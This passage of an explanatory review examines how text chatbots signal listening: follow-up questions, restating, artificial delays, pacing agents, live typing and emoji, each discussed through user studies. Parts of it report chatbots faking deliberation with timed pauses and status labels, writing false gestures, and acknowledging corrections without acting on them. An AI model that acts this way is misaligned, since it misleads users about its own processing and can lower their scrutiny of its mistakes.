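| Expressing sympathy | "I am so sorry to hear that", "I'm sorry for your loss" |
| Offering support | "I'm here for you" |
| Validating feelings | "completely understandable", "that's tough" |
| Claiming to understand | "I understand how you feel", "I hear you" |
| Encouraging | "You've got this", "I believe in you" |

Participants rarely sent a stock phrase alone. Only 13 messages were exactly "I am so sorry to hear that", and 97.5% of all messages were unique. Participants mostly combined stock phrases with one another or with something about the situation.

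The conversations that scored lowest for empathy were also the least predictable. On a measure of how much messages differed, the bottom tenth averaged 0.45 to 0.49 and the top tenth 0.35 to 0.38. A language model assigned the empathy scores, and when 150 people compared pairs of conversations, they mostly preferred the ones with clearly higher scores. One participant responded to a character whose mother had cancer by talking about their own mother's cancer and then advising a leave of absence, which didn't follow a template but wasn't good listening.

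Professional helpers, including the Childhelp counsellors, also use formulas. In the studies by Gueorguieva and colleagues, writers with a psychology background followed the template far more often than Reddit users did. Their training may have taught them a similar template, though the researchers can't rule out that a few secretly used AI.

A person in distress may also want a plain response. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who receive comfort judge it generously, and that noticing that someone means to comfort them may be enough to make them feel heard. Their experiment could not test this, because participants comforted characters played by language models. The suggestion also applies more clearly to a human friend than to a chatbot, since users may doubt that a program intends anything.

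But a stock phrase doesn't have to be empty. The Childhelp counsellor who wrote "I am sorry to hear Mama is sick" used one and added a single detail.

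## Can a text agent show attention without restating?

A text agent can also show attention by using what someone wrote without repeating it. Suppose a user with a nut allergy asks for a cake recipe. A recipe for plain sponge proves little, because most sponges contain no nuts. But if the user asks for an almond tart and gets a recipe that uses ground sunflower seeds instead, the agent must have taken the allergy into account, even if the reply never mentions it. The less likely a reply would have been without a detail, the better it shows that the agent took that detail in.

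Clark and Schaefer rank a relevant next contribution below even "I see" as evidence of understanding. That ranking makes sense for a routine answer, which may depend on only a word or two of the question. A reply that depends on several details at once is much stronger evidence.

### One message, three replies

Suppose the woman whose father died writes a few days later, "I'm giving Dad's eulogy on Friday. My brother wants three minutes and nothing about the hospital. I've written four pages and they're all about the hospital."

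| Kind of reply | Example | What it shows about the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "I see. That sounds really difficult." | It received a message, probably an unhappy one |
| Paraphrase | "Your brother wants something short that leaves out the hospital, but that's all you've been able to write about." | It compared the brother's request with her draft and found that they conflict |
| Reply that uses the content | "Maybe you had to get that down first. Is there a story from when he was well that you could tell in a couple of minutes?" | It found the conflict and worked out what sort of material would resolve it |

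The third reply doesn't mention the brother, the four pages or the hospital. But "when he was well" makes sense only as a contrast with what she has written, and "a couple of minutes" fits the time limit. The reply also gives her somewhere to start, whereas the paraphrase tells her what she already knows.

However, the third reply assumes that she wants to do what her brother asks. Perhaps she thinks the hospital belongs in the eulogy and would like help standing up to him. The words "been able to" in the paraphrase carry a similar assumption, but she can easily object that the hospital is all she *wants* to write about. To object to the third reply, she would have to notice the assumption behind the question, and she might just start looking for a story instead.

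### Ways to use a message

A follow-up question asks for more about something the user said. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counts such questions as implicit signs of understanding, whereas a clarifying question tries to prevent a misunderstanding. The paper passes on a test for telling them apart. If "OK" sounds awkward in front of the question, it is probably a clarification. In one of the paper's examples, someone's friends at work are upset because she is leaving for a new job. A human supporter calls this awkward and asks, "Are you happy about the new position?" GPT-3.5, given the same conversation, tells her that it understands why she would feel down. The human's question asks how she feels about the job, which she had not mentioned.

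The best-known evidence that follow-up questions work comes from conversations between people. In *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017) had strangers get to know each other in online chats and told some of them to ask more questions than others. People liked partners who asked more questions and rated them as more responsive, a measure that includes listening and understanding. The link was particularly clear for follow-up questions. In a separate speed-dating analysis, people who asked more follow-ups were more likely to get a second date. But the chat instructions varied only the number of questions, so the evidence for follow-ups in particular is correlational. Questions from a chatbot may also seem less flattering, since users may doubt that it is curious.

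An agent can also address every part of a long message, including a requirement mentioned only in passing. This is useful whether or not it makes the user feel heard, but users may not notice when something is missing. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people advice on everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, some of which broke a stated requirement. Participants later said they had noticed the specific problem in only 40% to 50% of the faulty replies.

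A correct inference can be more noticeable than a restatement. For *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, Liu, Calle and colleagues (2025) had 29 American smokers type to a GPT-4-based counselling chatbot for about half an hour, then interviewed 25 of them. One had typed "wait" instead of "weight" and was pleased that the chatbot answered about weight. It had inferred the meaning from the rest of the conversation, whereas repeating the user's words would have repeated the mistake.

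Bringing up a detail later shows that the agent remembers it and can tell when it matters. Failing to do this can look like inattention. The 2020 interview chatbot annoyed a football fan by asking about his hobbies. It handled each topic separately, so it couldn't use his introduction to ask which team he supported instead.

The length and form of a reply can also show whether the agent understood the request. Someone who asks which of two slogans is better probably wants a choice and a reason, and an essay on branding would suggest that the agent had registered only the topic. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that language models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns in real chat logs, compared with 5% of turns by people playing the part of an assistant.

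These methods depend more on detail than on warmth, and models can be better at one than the other. *HEART* (2026) compares replies by people and language models in 300 emotional-support conversations. Other models scored the replies separately for empathy and for "attunement" (tracking the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation). GPT-5 ranked at the 91st percentile for attunement but only the 69th for empathy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked at the 34th for attunement and the 48th for empathy. When the judging models disagreed with human raters about which reply was better, the models were more likely to favour warm but generic replies. This suggests that general sympathy impressed the human raters less than it did the models, although the raters were reading other people's conversations rather than their own.

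### What made people feel heard

Kriz, Kluger and Lyddy (2021), in *Feeling Heard: Experiences of Listening (or Not) at Work*, asked 41 employees of an American bank about important occasions when someone at work did or didn't listen to them. They collected 47 stories of feeling heard and 34 of feeling unheard. The two kinds of story differed in whether the listener's response met the speaker's needs and expectations. The researchers had first coded everything the listeners did, but those behaviours didn't reliably separate the two kinds.

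In 28 of the 47 stories of feeling heard, the listener later acted on the matter, and in two more the listener was still trying. One employee had been wheeling clients' safety deposit boxes on a chair because someone had taken the cart. He repeatedly asked his manager for a new cart. The manager said he was working on it, but nothing happened until a new manager took over and got one within three days. In 11 of the 34 stories of feeling unheard, the listener seemed open at first but then did too little. Another employee remembered being told "oh it sounds great!" about an idea that nobody followed up.

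In the other 17 stories of feeling heard, the conversation alone was enough. One man praised a manager who offered no solution to the problems at his branch but was the first person willing to discuss them. People don't always want action, so a listener has to work out whether they do.

These memories were of significant events and came from employees whom the bank considered at least average performers. Most of the listeners were senior to them. A chatbot usually can't order a cart, but it can act on a message within its reply, for instance by drafting a three-minute eulogy. A user who wanted the eulogy may find a paraphrase as unsatisfying as "it sounds great".

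One smoker in the study by Liu and colleagues was impressed that the chatbot recalled things they could do when they felt the urge to smoke, such as playing the piano, and said this "made me feel like I could really be helped". Another said it "seemed to listen to me" and didn't seem to give canned responses. Users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also valued continuity and the way a chatbot learned from earlier exchanges.

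But every smoker used the same chatbot, so the study can't show how much the recall contributed. The chatbot also restated things all the time, often before asking a question. For example, it would mention that stress was a trigger and then ask which situations set it off. Each person had only one session, so the recall covered minutes rather than weeks. Several participants wanted the chatbot to get in touch if they stopped using it. Similarly, one bank employee felt heard by a manager who checked in with her every week.

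### How often language models ask

Good questions may show attention, but language models have often failed to ask them. In their 2023 paper, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and requests for charitable donations. For each message written by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write a replacement based on the same preceding conversation, so that they could compare the model's message with the person's.

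| Share of messages in emotional-support conversations | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Acknowledgement only | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% |

Across all three collections, the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to do one of these things. The gap probably has more to do with training than with what language models can do. Another version of GPT-3.5, trained to follow instructions but not tuned for chat, asked follow-up questions in 29% of its emotional-support messages, about as often as people. The chat version reached 42%, well above the human rate, when given a prompt designed to encourage questions.

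A 2025 study by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues used logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and found that people were three times as likely as the models to ask for clarification and sixteen times as likely to follow up. But the people in those logs were users, whose reasons for asking questions differ from an assistant's. In other conversations the researchers analysed, a person played the assistant and asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models. Follow-ups are better evidence of a gap between models and human assistants, because users asked 15.6 times as many as the models but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

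Users also had to correct misunderstandings more often with the models, in 18% of their turns compared with 3% with a human assistant. The tasks differed, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap still suggests that a 2% clarification rate was too low for the models' conversations.

The 2023 study found that models gave too few acknowledgements and the 2025 study found that they gave too many, at least partly because the studies defined acknowledgements differently. The 2023 study counted only messages that did nothing except acknowledge, while the 2025 study also counted phrases like "I can help you write a story" at the start of an answer. The 2025 researchers thought these phrases gave users a false sense of being understood.

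Newer models still rarely ask questions when a request is vague. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, started with 250 detailed requests to a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications might become "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. The rates were no higher when the details remained but the purpose was unclear.

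The rate depends a lot on what is missing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), when researchers removed the subject of a factual question, five models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. That figure includes refusals, and a question with no subject is harder to guess at than a vague request for help.

Models can identify a question as ambiguous and still answer it without seeking clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that most of the ten older models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could identify well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer the same questions, none sought clarification more than about 5% of the time. But the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so they would have asked far too often if they had sought clarification each time.

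Telling a model to ask more questions can have the same result. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to do this, it asked questions for about 47% of the vaguest requests but also for about 43% of the complete ones. They also trained it on a map of possible conversations, rewarding each question for the missing details it brought out and for how good an answer it could lead to. The trained model asked questions for about 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones. The user in these tests was another program that always answered relevant questions helpfully, so real people may be less patient.

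Badly chosen questions can suggest inattention too. Someone who has just explained a problem carefully may conclude from an unnecessary question that nobody read the explanation. *LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

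Most of this research concerns requests for information or help with a task, and the researchers never asked users whether they felt heard. The research shows that models seldom use one of the clearest signs of attention available in text, but not how much users miss it.

### Feeling understood while being misunderstood

Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant asks about people's preferences and then uses the answers. Each participant read about three situations, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Each situation involved three smaller decisions, and each decision had a fixed requirement and a preference that the participant hadn't yet stated. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked about two of the preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then gave advice that respected their answers. The other half got advice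 straight away.

Each participant received three replies, two of which broke a requirement. For example, a reply might recommend a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive after the deadline.

| Result | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| How well the assistant understood their requirements and preferences (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
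| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people feel better understood, but those people also checked less and accepted more mistakes. Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so this wasn't simply because they trusted the assistant more. Participants accepted 60% of replies with a mistake in a decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was in the decision it hadn't asked about. They pointed out the mistake 23% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second.

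Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who have answered a question and seen their answer reflected in the advice may treat that part of the problem as settled. The same participants were asked questions and given tailored advice, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also prepared the advice beforehand and planted the mistakes, so the results don't show how often a real assistant would mislead people in this way.

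Still, this is a serious problem for the idea that agents should show attention by using what the user said. A reply can use one detail so well that the user assumes it has dealt with the rest. A short restatement of the requirements, such as "keypad entry, installed within a week, and access for your neighbour", would put the deadline next to the delivery date and might make the mistake easier to spot, though the experiment didn't test this.

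### When a recalled detail is unwelcome

A woman whose father has died might be glad if a chatbot remembered him when she asked for help with a eulogy. She might feel differently if she asked for a soup recipe a month later and the chatbot suggested one to comfort her after his death. Both replies show that the chatbot remembered, but she had no reason to expect his death to come up when she asked for a recipe. A friend who remembered might tactfully not mention it.

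In the flossing study by Cox and colleagues, people whose exact words the chatbot quoted a week later worried more about how much personal information it was collecting, which is some evidence of this discomfort. An agent can avoid some of this by using a detail without mentioning it, for instance by not suggesting that she ring her dad for his recipe. But then she may never realise that it remembered, so the most tactful way to use a detail can also be the one that shows attention least.

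### When restating is the better choice

None of these studies compared a paraphrase with an equally specific reply that restated nothing, so the choice between them has to depend partly on what could go wrong. Restating is worth the extra words when a misunderstanding would be serious and the answer itself wouldn't reveal it. An agent about to book a flight should repeat the date and the airport, because the user may not discover a mistake until it is expensive to fix. Restating also helps when a message is long and tangled and the agent has had to decide what matters most.

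If two readings of a message call for different replies, the agent can restate only the unclear part. It could ask the woman, "Do you want to leave the hospital out, or is that only what your brother wants?" This repeats a little of her message, but it also reveals an assumption that suggesting a happier story would have hidden.

Restating can also be better when there is nothing to solve. Someone who writes that their father died last night may not want a suggestion, and even a thoughtful question takes effort to answer. A simple, accurate restatement of the loss lets them decide whether to say more.

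When a user corrects a paraphrase, the agent has to act on the correction as well as accept it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that models can acknowledge a correction without changing what they do, most noticeably in coding tasks, where later work builds on early assumptions. The overall gap was modest, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its behaviour slightly more often than it acknowledged the correction. If the woman explains that she wants the hospital in the eulogy, "Got it, thank you for clarifying" means little if the next draft leaves the hospital out.

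## Can timing, live typing or emoji stand in for a nod?

Besides the words of its reply, a text-only agent can wait before answering, show that it is "typing", or react to a message with an emoji. Some experimental chatbots also have live typing, which lets them read a message while the user is still writing it and respond before it is finished. A listener can nod in the middle of a story without taking over the turn, and in text, only live typing lets an agent do the same. A delay or a typing indicator comes after the user has pressed send, so at best it suggests that the agent is considering the message.

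### Delays and typing indicators

A chatbot can read and answer a long message within half a second. Because no person could, and users may judge chatbots by what they know of people, some designers slowed their chatbots down. In *Faster Is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) compared a customer-service chatbot that answered almost instantly with one whose delay depended on the complexity of its reply and the user's message. People found the delayed version more human, felt more social presence (the sense of being in contact with someone), and were more satisfied with the conversation.

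Other researchers found that delays made a chatbot less likeable. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues later tested whether this effect depends on what users are used to, in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (2022). In their laboratory, 202 people from a student pool asked what they knew was a chatbot for a better mobile phone plan. It answered some of them within 0.4 seconds and the others after 2.3 seconds on average.

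| Average social presence (1 to 7) | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| People who had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| People who had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

The delay helped with people new to chatbots and did harm with those who had used them before. The researchers think newcomers expected replies at a human pace, while experienced users had learned to expect instant answers. A study can't assign people prior experience with chatbots, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible. The delay barely changed people's intention to use the chatbot again (4.47 out of 7, compared with 4.44 for instant replies).

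On this evidence, a short artificial delay should do little for most users today, since few are newcomers. But their expectations may have shifted again, because current language models often take many seconds to answer a hard question. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home. The first words of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group.

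In NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better*, people who waited only two seconds for the chatbot's replies rated them as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Usefulness ratings were highest with a nine-second delay. Participants often took the wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some who waited a long time became frustrated or doubted the system's reliability. The delay didn't noticeably change how they used the chatbot.

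These ratings measure the quality of an answer. An answer can seem well considered without making anyone feel listened to, and nobody in this experiment was confiding in the chatbot.

Users who are waiting for a reply also need some sign that the program is still running. In chats between people, "typing…" means that someone is probably composing a reply, and ChatGPT has used a pulsing dot for a similar purpose. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, such an indicator is even weaker evidence of understanding than an acknowledgement, because it would look the same whatever the user had written.

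Some designers explain the delay to users. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested written justifications for it. They suggest that studies of delay conflict partly because users have nothing to help them interpret it. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a line such as "Analyzing your request..." made a chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy. But a program can display that line even when it isn't analysing anything.

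### Pauses copied from counsellors

All these chatbots paused for much the same reason after every message, whereas a good counsellor's reasons vary. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a text agent to pause for different reasons too. They call this context-aware pacing, where pacing means choosing how long to stay silent before replying.

They began with ten YouTube videos of real or simulated counselling sessions, each 20 to 60 minutes long, on subjects such as exam anxiety and dating. Three researchers noted what prompted each of the counsellor's silences, how long it lasted, and what the counsellor said around it. They also counted the times a counsellor answered at once. They sorted the resulting 289 instances into eight strategies, which they wrote into the agent's instructions.

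| Strategy | When the agent should use it | What it should then say | Planned wait before replying | Share of instances in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve | The user asks a factual or practical question | A direct answer | None | 29.1% |
| Reconfirm | The user is vague or contradictory | The user's key phrase, as a question | 2.5–3 seconds | 27.3% |
| Recognize | The user describes an experience or feeling | A reflection, with pauses inside it | 0.5–1 second | 21.5% |
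| Reconsider | The user states a rigid belief, such as "I'll never be good enough" | A gentle question about the belief | 2.5–3 seconds | 5.9% |
| Resonate | The user shares something highly emotional | An empathic remark and an open question | 3.5–15 seconds | 5.9% |
| Re-engage | The user trails off | A few words to continue from, such as "And because..." | 2.5–3 seconds | 4.2% |
| Reposition | The user seems stuck in blame or hopelessness | An acknowledgement and another way to see it | 5.5–6 seconds | 4.2% |
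| Holding | The user is in intense distress | A calming prompt | 3.5–16 seconds | 2.1% |

When a user sends a message, GPT-4o reads it along with the earlier conversation, picks one strategy and sets the length of the silence in milliseconds. It then writes a reply following that strategy's instructions, and the software holds the reply back for the chosen time. The software also pauses briefly as the reply appears on the screen, for about a tenth of a second at a comma and one to two seconds at an ellipsis.

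A status bar shows what is supposedly happening, such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly" during a Resonate silence. If the user types nothing for a minute, the agent checks in with a line like "I'm still here if you want to continue."

Suppose the woman whose father died writes that she can't stop crying and that everything feels overwhelming. The instructions include a very similar message as an example and assign it Holding and an eight-second silence. The status bar would read "Assistant is in holding space". The agent would suggest that she breathe in for three seconds and out for three. It would then fall silent before continuing.

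This carefully copies the counsellors' timing, but a client can end a counsellor's silence by going on with the story. The chatbot user has already sent her message and has only a status bar to look at.

### Did people feel that the pausing agent listened?

Jiang and colleagues tested the agent on 50 people aged 18 to 34, most of them students. Half talked to the pausing agent and half to a control version, also based on GPT-4o, that replied as soon as it could. Everyone had two conversations of at least ten minutes, playing someone burnt out at work in one and someone with an increasingly distant partner in the other.

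| Rating of the pausing agent compared with the control | Career conversation | Relationship conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived listening | Higher (5.74 against 5.05 out of 7, *p* = 0.016) | No significant difference |
| Affective trust (it seems to care) | Higher (5.45 against 4.73, *p* = 0.024) | No significant difference |
| Cognitive trust (it seems competent) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
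| Human-likeness | Higher (*p* = 0.011) | Higher (*p* = 0.039) |
| Smoothness | Higher (*p* = 0.024) | Higher (*p* = 0.010) |
| Interactivity | Higher (*p* = 0.001) | Higher (*p* = 0.002) |

Some participants described the pauses in physical terms. One compared them to "a sigh or a small breath", another to a friend's comforting pat, and a third imagined a tilt of the head. A participant who had asked whether to check a partner's phone found the advice more convincing because the chatbot took longer to give it.

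So for some people a pause can stand in for a nod. But the improvement in perceived listening is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of how the researchers measured it. Three of the six questions about listening are about pace itself, including whether the chatbot's "response speed effectively conveyed a good listening attitude". The only question about interactivity is whether the pace was interactive. People who had just watched a chatbot pause noticeably might well agree with such statements without feeling any better understood.

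The researchers also made 12 comparisons. Under a strict correction for that number, only the two results for interactivity would remain significant.

The two versions differed in more than timing. The control had instructions only to hold a supportive and reflective conversation, while the pausing agent had instructions to reflect feelings back, repeat key phrases as questions, and thank people for sharing. These are standard active listening techniques, and Xiao and colleagues had already shown with their interview chatbot that such wording can improve ratings without deliberate pauses. The status bars also differed, with the control displaying only "Thinking..." and "Answering...".

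Jiang and colleagues used software to check whether the two versions said different things, and found that replies from different versions were about as similar in meaning as replies from the same version. But this kind of measure mostly picks up what a reply is about. Zhan and colleagues found that a similar measure missed large differences in how chatbots and people comfort someone. "A bit tiring sometimes?" and a list of tips on tiredness are about the same thing, but only the question sounds like listening. A cleaner test would show the same replies, under the same status bar, with and without the pauses.

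In the trial, users of the pausing agent also took more turns and used more emotional words and more words like "I" and "my". The researchers interpret this as deeper self-disclosure, but the word counts are totals, so they would rise with the number of messages even if no single message were more revealing. About a third of the agent's replies were of the Reconfirm and Re-engage types, which also prompt the user to say more. The average message was only slightly longer (19.9 words, compared with 18.2), and the difference was not quite significant.

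The pauses seemed to help more with career problems than with relationship problems, which is surprising because one would expect a sympathetic silence to matter more in the second case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people discussing their careers wanted advice as well as comfort, and valued signs that the agent was thinking. This fits the findings of Tan and colleagues. But the difference may also be due to the quality of the agent's replies or to chance. The agent chose the strategy the researchers thought right in 91% of its career replies but only 81% of its relationship replies, and with 25 people in each group, a real effect can easily show up in one conversation and not in the other.

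The trial barely tested long silences. The agent used Holding eight times and Resonate 15 times in 426 replies, and about four-fifths of its replies had a planned wait of three seconds or less. The participants were also playing a role, so the trial provides little evidence about pauses after something truly painful.

Some participants just found the agent slow. The pause was meant to convey effort, but one participant said that if an AI is this slow, "you didn't even put in the effort". Another wondered if the system was malfunctioning, a third thought the status bar was an excuse for loading problems, and a fourth forgot what they were going to say next. All the participants came from East Asian backgrounds, and the researchers note that silence can be a sign of respect there. People from other cultures might be less patient.

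The researchers also warn that a pause raises expectations. A generic reply is disappointing at any speed, but more so after ten seconds of apparent reflection. They cite an earlier study in which a slow algorithm gained people's trust when its advice was accurate and lost it when the advice was wrong. They think a long silence during a crisis could feel like abandonment. They recommend long pauses only when the system is confident that its reply will be worthwhile, and a quick, simple acknowledgement otherwise.

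### Watching each other type

A pause before a reply can't help someone while they are telling a story, because it starts when they have finished. To respond earlier, a listener has to see the text as the storyteller types it, which was possible with the split-screen program that Clark and Brennan described.

Kim, Chang and Bak (2025), in *Beyond Turn-taking*, studied how people use live typing before building a chatbot that uses it. Seven pairs of close friends, colleagues or strangers had ten minutes to choose songs, dinner menus and films for a group trip. Each person could see the other's typing letter by letter and type at the same time.

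All 14 started typing before their partner had finished. They sometimes typed backchannels, such as "yeah", in the middle of the other person's sentence. They also answered questions early. One person had only typed "Do you remember who the movie direc" when the other began offering the name Bong Joon-ho. When both were typing at once, one often deleted their text and let the other continue.

This suggests that people stop murmuring in text because an ordinary chat window doesn't show them a message as it is being typed, not because they no longer want to murmur. The early answer is also better evidence of listening than the "yeah", because it shows that the reader had anticipated the rest of the question, and the writer can see at once if the guess is wrong.

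Participants said that live typing made the other person seem more present and kept them focused on the chat. One enjoyed typing a joke and then deleting it, so that the other person saw it but it didn't stay in the chat.

Others were uneasy about being watched. Live typing takes away the chance to revise a sentence in private, and one person became more cautious because their partner could see even what they typed without thinking. Another expected it to be tiring over a longer conversation, "as if my initial thoughts were being monitored". A third person would use it with close friends but probably not with people they knew less well.

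### A chatbot that says "yeah" while the user types

Kim and colleagues then built OverlapBot, which reads unfinished messages and can respond to them. It has to decide whether to wait or respond, whether to give a backchannel or an answer, and what words to use. *Text Overlap*, a shorter paper on the same system (Kim, Chang and Bak, 2025), illustrates these decisions with a question about painting.

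| What the user has typed so far | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| "Have" | Wait |
| "Have you painted" | Say "Mm-hmm" |
| "Have you painted anything recently?" | Answer |

The "Mm-hmm" is a strange choice. Listeners murmur during stories, but hardly anyone does it halfway through a short question.

Eighteen people, 23 years old on average, each talked to OverlapBot and to a conventional chatbot for about ten minutes, in random order. They could talk about anything, but the researchers suggested questions such as whether they would rather speak every language or communicate with animals.

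| Average per conversation | Conventional chatbot | OverlapBot |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by the user | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Messages sent by the chatbot | 7.3 | 16.9 |
| Length of a user's message | 62 | 43 |
| Length of a chatbot's message | 178 | 133 |

Users therefore took 72% more turns with OverlapBot, and the chatbot took 130% more. The extra turns don't necessarily mean a much livelier conversation, because a "yeah" from the chatbot could count as a turn and users' messages were about a third shorter. Multiplying the averages suggests that users wrote only about a fifth more text in total. They took about 50% more turns per minute.

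OverlapBot was active during only a small part of the users' typing. Both sides were pressing keys or producing text at the same time for 6% of the conversation.

Many participants felt that the chatbot was paying attention. One said that "real-time responses like 'yeah'" made it seem less like an AI. Participants didn't reply to these backchannels, just as people don't reply to a murmur. They also used the chatbot's early answers to check whether it had understood, which a nod wouldn't have let them do. They could then finish the message, change it or stop.

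Unlike the human pairs, these users complained more about being interrupted or rushed than about being watched. One compared the chatbot to "an annoying friend who interrupts". Another felt they had to type quickly to keep up, and wished it would let them finish. A third disliked getting reactions while asking a question. Some found the chatbot's answers too short and poorly structured.

The comparison favours OverlapBot in some ways. The conventional chatbot showed its reply only once it was complete, whereas most chat products display a reply as the model generates it, so OverlapBot's speed advantage over them would be smaller. The conventional chatbot also used the standard version of Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, while OverlapBot used a version retrained on telephone conversations and instructions. Differences in how the two chatbots wrote could have affected what people thought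 of them. The researchers relied on interviews and open questions, and didn't measure whether people felt heard.

### Why ordinary chat products wait for the send button

OverlapBot's interface sends every keystroke to a server, so the model has to keep deciding whether to respond to text that is still changing. If the user interrupts an answer, the software must stop generating it, remove it or mark it as unfinished, and generate another one.

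The hardest part is knowing when to respond. Kim and colleagues first tried this with ChatGPT, which interrupted far too often. When a user had typed "how about doing someth", it might add "..ing fun?". On test data, their retrained model made the expected choice between waiting and responding 67% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. But the expected choices are themselves questionable. The researchers made part of the data by cutting written instructions off at random points and marking some of the cuts as good moments to respond. The rest came from telephone calls, in which listeners could also hear the speaker's voice.

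Guessing early can also cause problems. In one of the researchers' sample conversations, a user who loved the twist in a film can't remember who directed it. The chatbot names Bong Joon-ho, although nothing the user has typed identifies the film. In the trial, when someone deleted a question and typed another, the chatbot sometimes kept working on the old one, which delayed the answer they wanted.

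Processing messages as users type them takes more computation, which gives companies that run ordinary chatbots an obvious reason to avoid it. The woman's story about her father is five sentences, or about 50 words. A conventional system runs the model on it once. A live one might have to decide whether to respond after every word, and mostly decide to do nothing. Full-duplex voice models already require similar computation, but people expect to be heard as they speak.

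Privacy is another reason. Suppose she types "I should have gone on Tuesday" and then deletes it. A live system would already have received the sentence, and the company might have to decide whether to store it. The agent could infer from it that she feels guilty and might reply more perceptively, but she might be horrified that it had read something she chose not to send. Kim and colleagues recommend letting users control whether their typing is visible, and adjusting how often the chatbot interjects.

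An app could provide some of the benefit without live typing. If it let her send the story in several messages and waited until she had finished, the agent could put a brief "oh no" under the message about his death. The agent would still have to guess whether she had finished, but it would read only what she had chosen to send.

### Emoji and written gestures

An emoji reaction, such as a heart or thumbs-up attached to a message, is in one way the closest thing ordinary messaging has to a nod. It doesn't take a turn, and it marks a particular message without repeating it. A friend can send one while the other person is writing the next part of the story. A chatbot that answers every message in full has less use for reactions, because its reply already shows that the message arrived.

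Most reactions are also generic. A sad face suits almost any bad news, and choosing one requires little more than telling good news from bad. The robot in the study by Tran and colleagues gave a similarly generic response when it murmured "oh no" with a matching expression, and people didn't rate it as significantly more attentive for that. A badly chosen emoji can be worse than none. The last thing the woman's father sent her was a thumbs-up, so a thumbs-up from the chatbot could be painful.

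An agent can also describe a gesture, for instance by writing "nods" between asterisks. Listeners nod almost without effort and often without noticing, but a written nod is a deliberate statement, and it is false because the agent has no head. This may not matter in a role-play, where the user has agreed to imagine a character with a body.

The experiments on pacing and live typing provide little direct evidence about emoji or written gestures. Jiang and colleagues told both versions of their agent not to use emoji. Their status bar comes fairly close to a written gesture, since "Assistant is reflecting quietly" describes something a listener might do. Some participants accepted it, but one saw it as an excuse for loading problems, so such a label can backfire. Jiang and colleagues also mention a proposal to display an agent's supposed empathic response in a second text channel next to the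 conversation. This would keep the gesture from interrupting the reply, but users would still have to believe it.

### Is it honest to pause for effect?

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the software held back GPT-4o's output until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. People who thought the AI was deliberating were mostly waiting for a timer. Their mistake was understandable, because a longer wait often does mean more work, but it gave them a better opinion of answers from the same model.

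The technology journalist Mike Elgan objects to deliberately slow replies. In *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”* (2026), he says that they are a way to make people trust an answer more, and that the proposal makes him trust the researchers less. Tan and colleagues themselves say that designers can adjust the delay and that this has ethical implications.

The objection is stronger for an agent that offers emotional support. Someone who thinks an agent has reflected on their troubles may confide more in it, or follow its advice with less scrutiny. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who felt better understood also accepted more of the assistant's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for building trust can be used to manipulate people or obtain private information.

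There is a reasonable case for artificial pauses too. Counsellors also stay silent on purpose, sometimes when they already know what they will say, and this isn't considered fraud. A pause can also help users directly, whether or not they believe the machine is thinking. One of Jiang's participants liked having time to read the reply line by line and start on an answer, and another found the information arrived in manageable layers. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a well-presented delay helped people tell good advice from bad.

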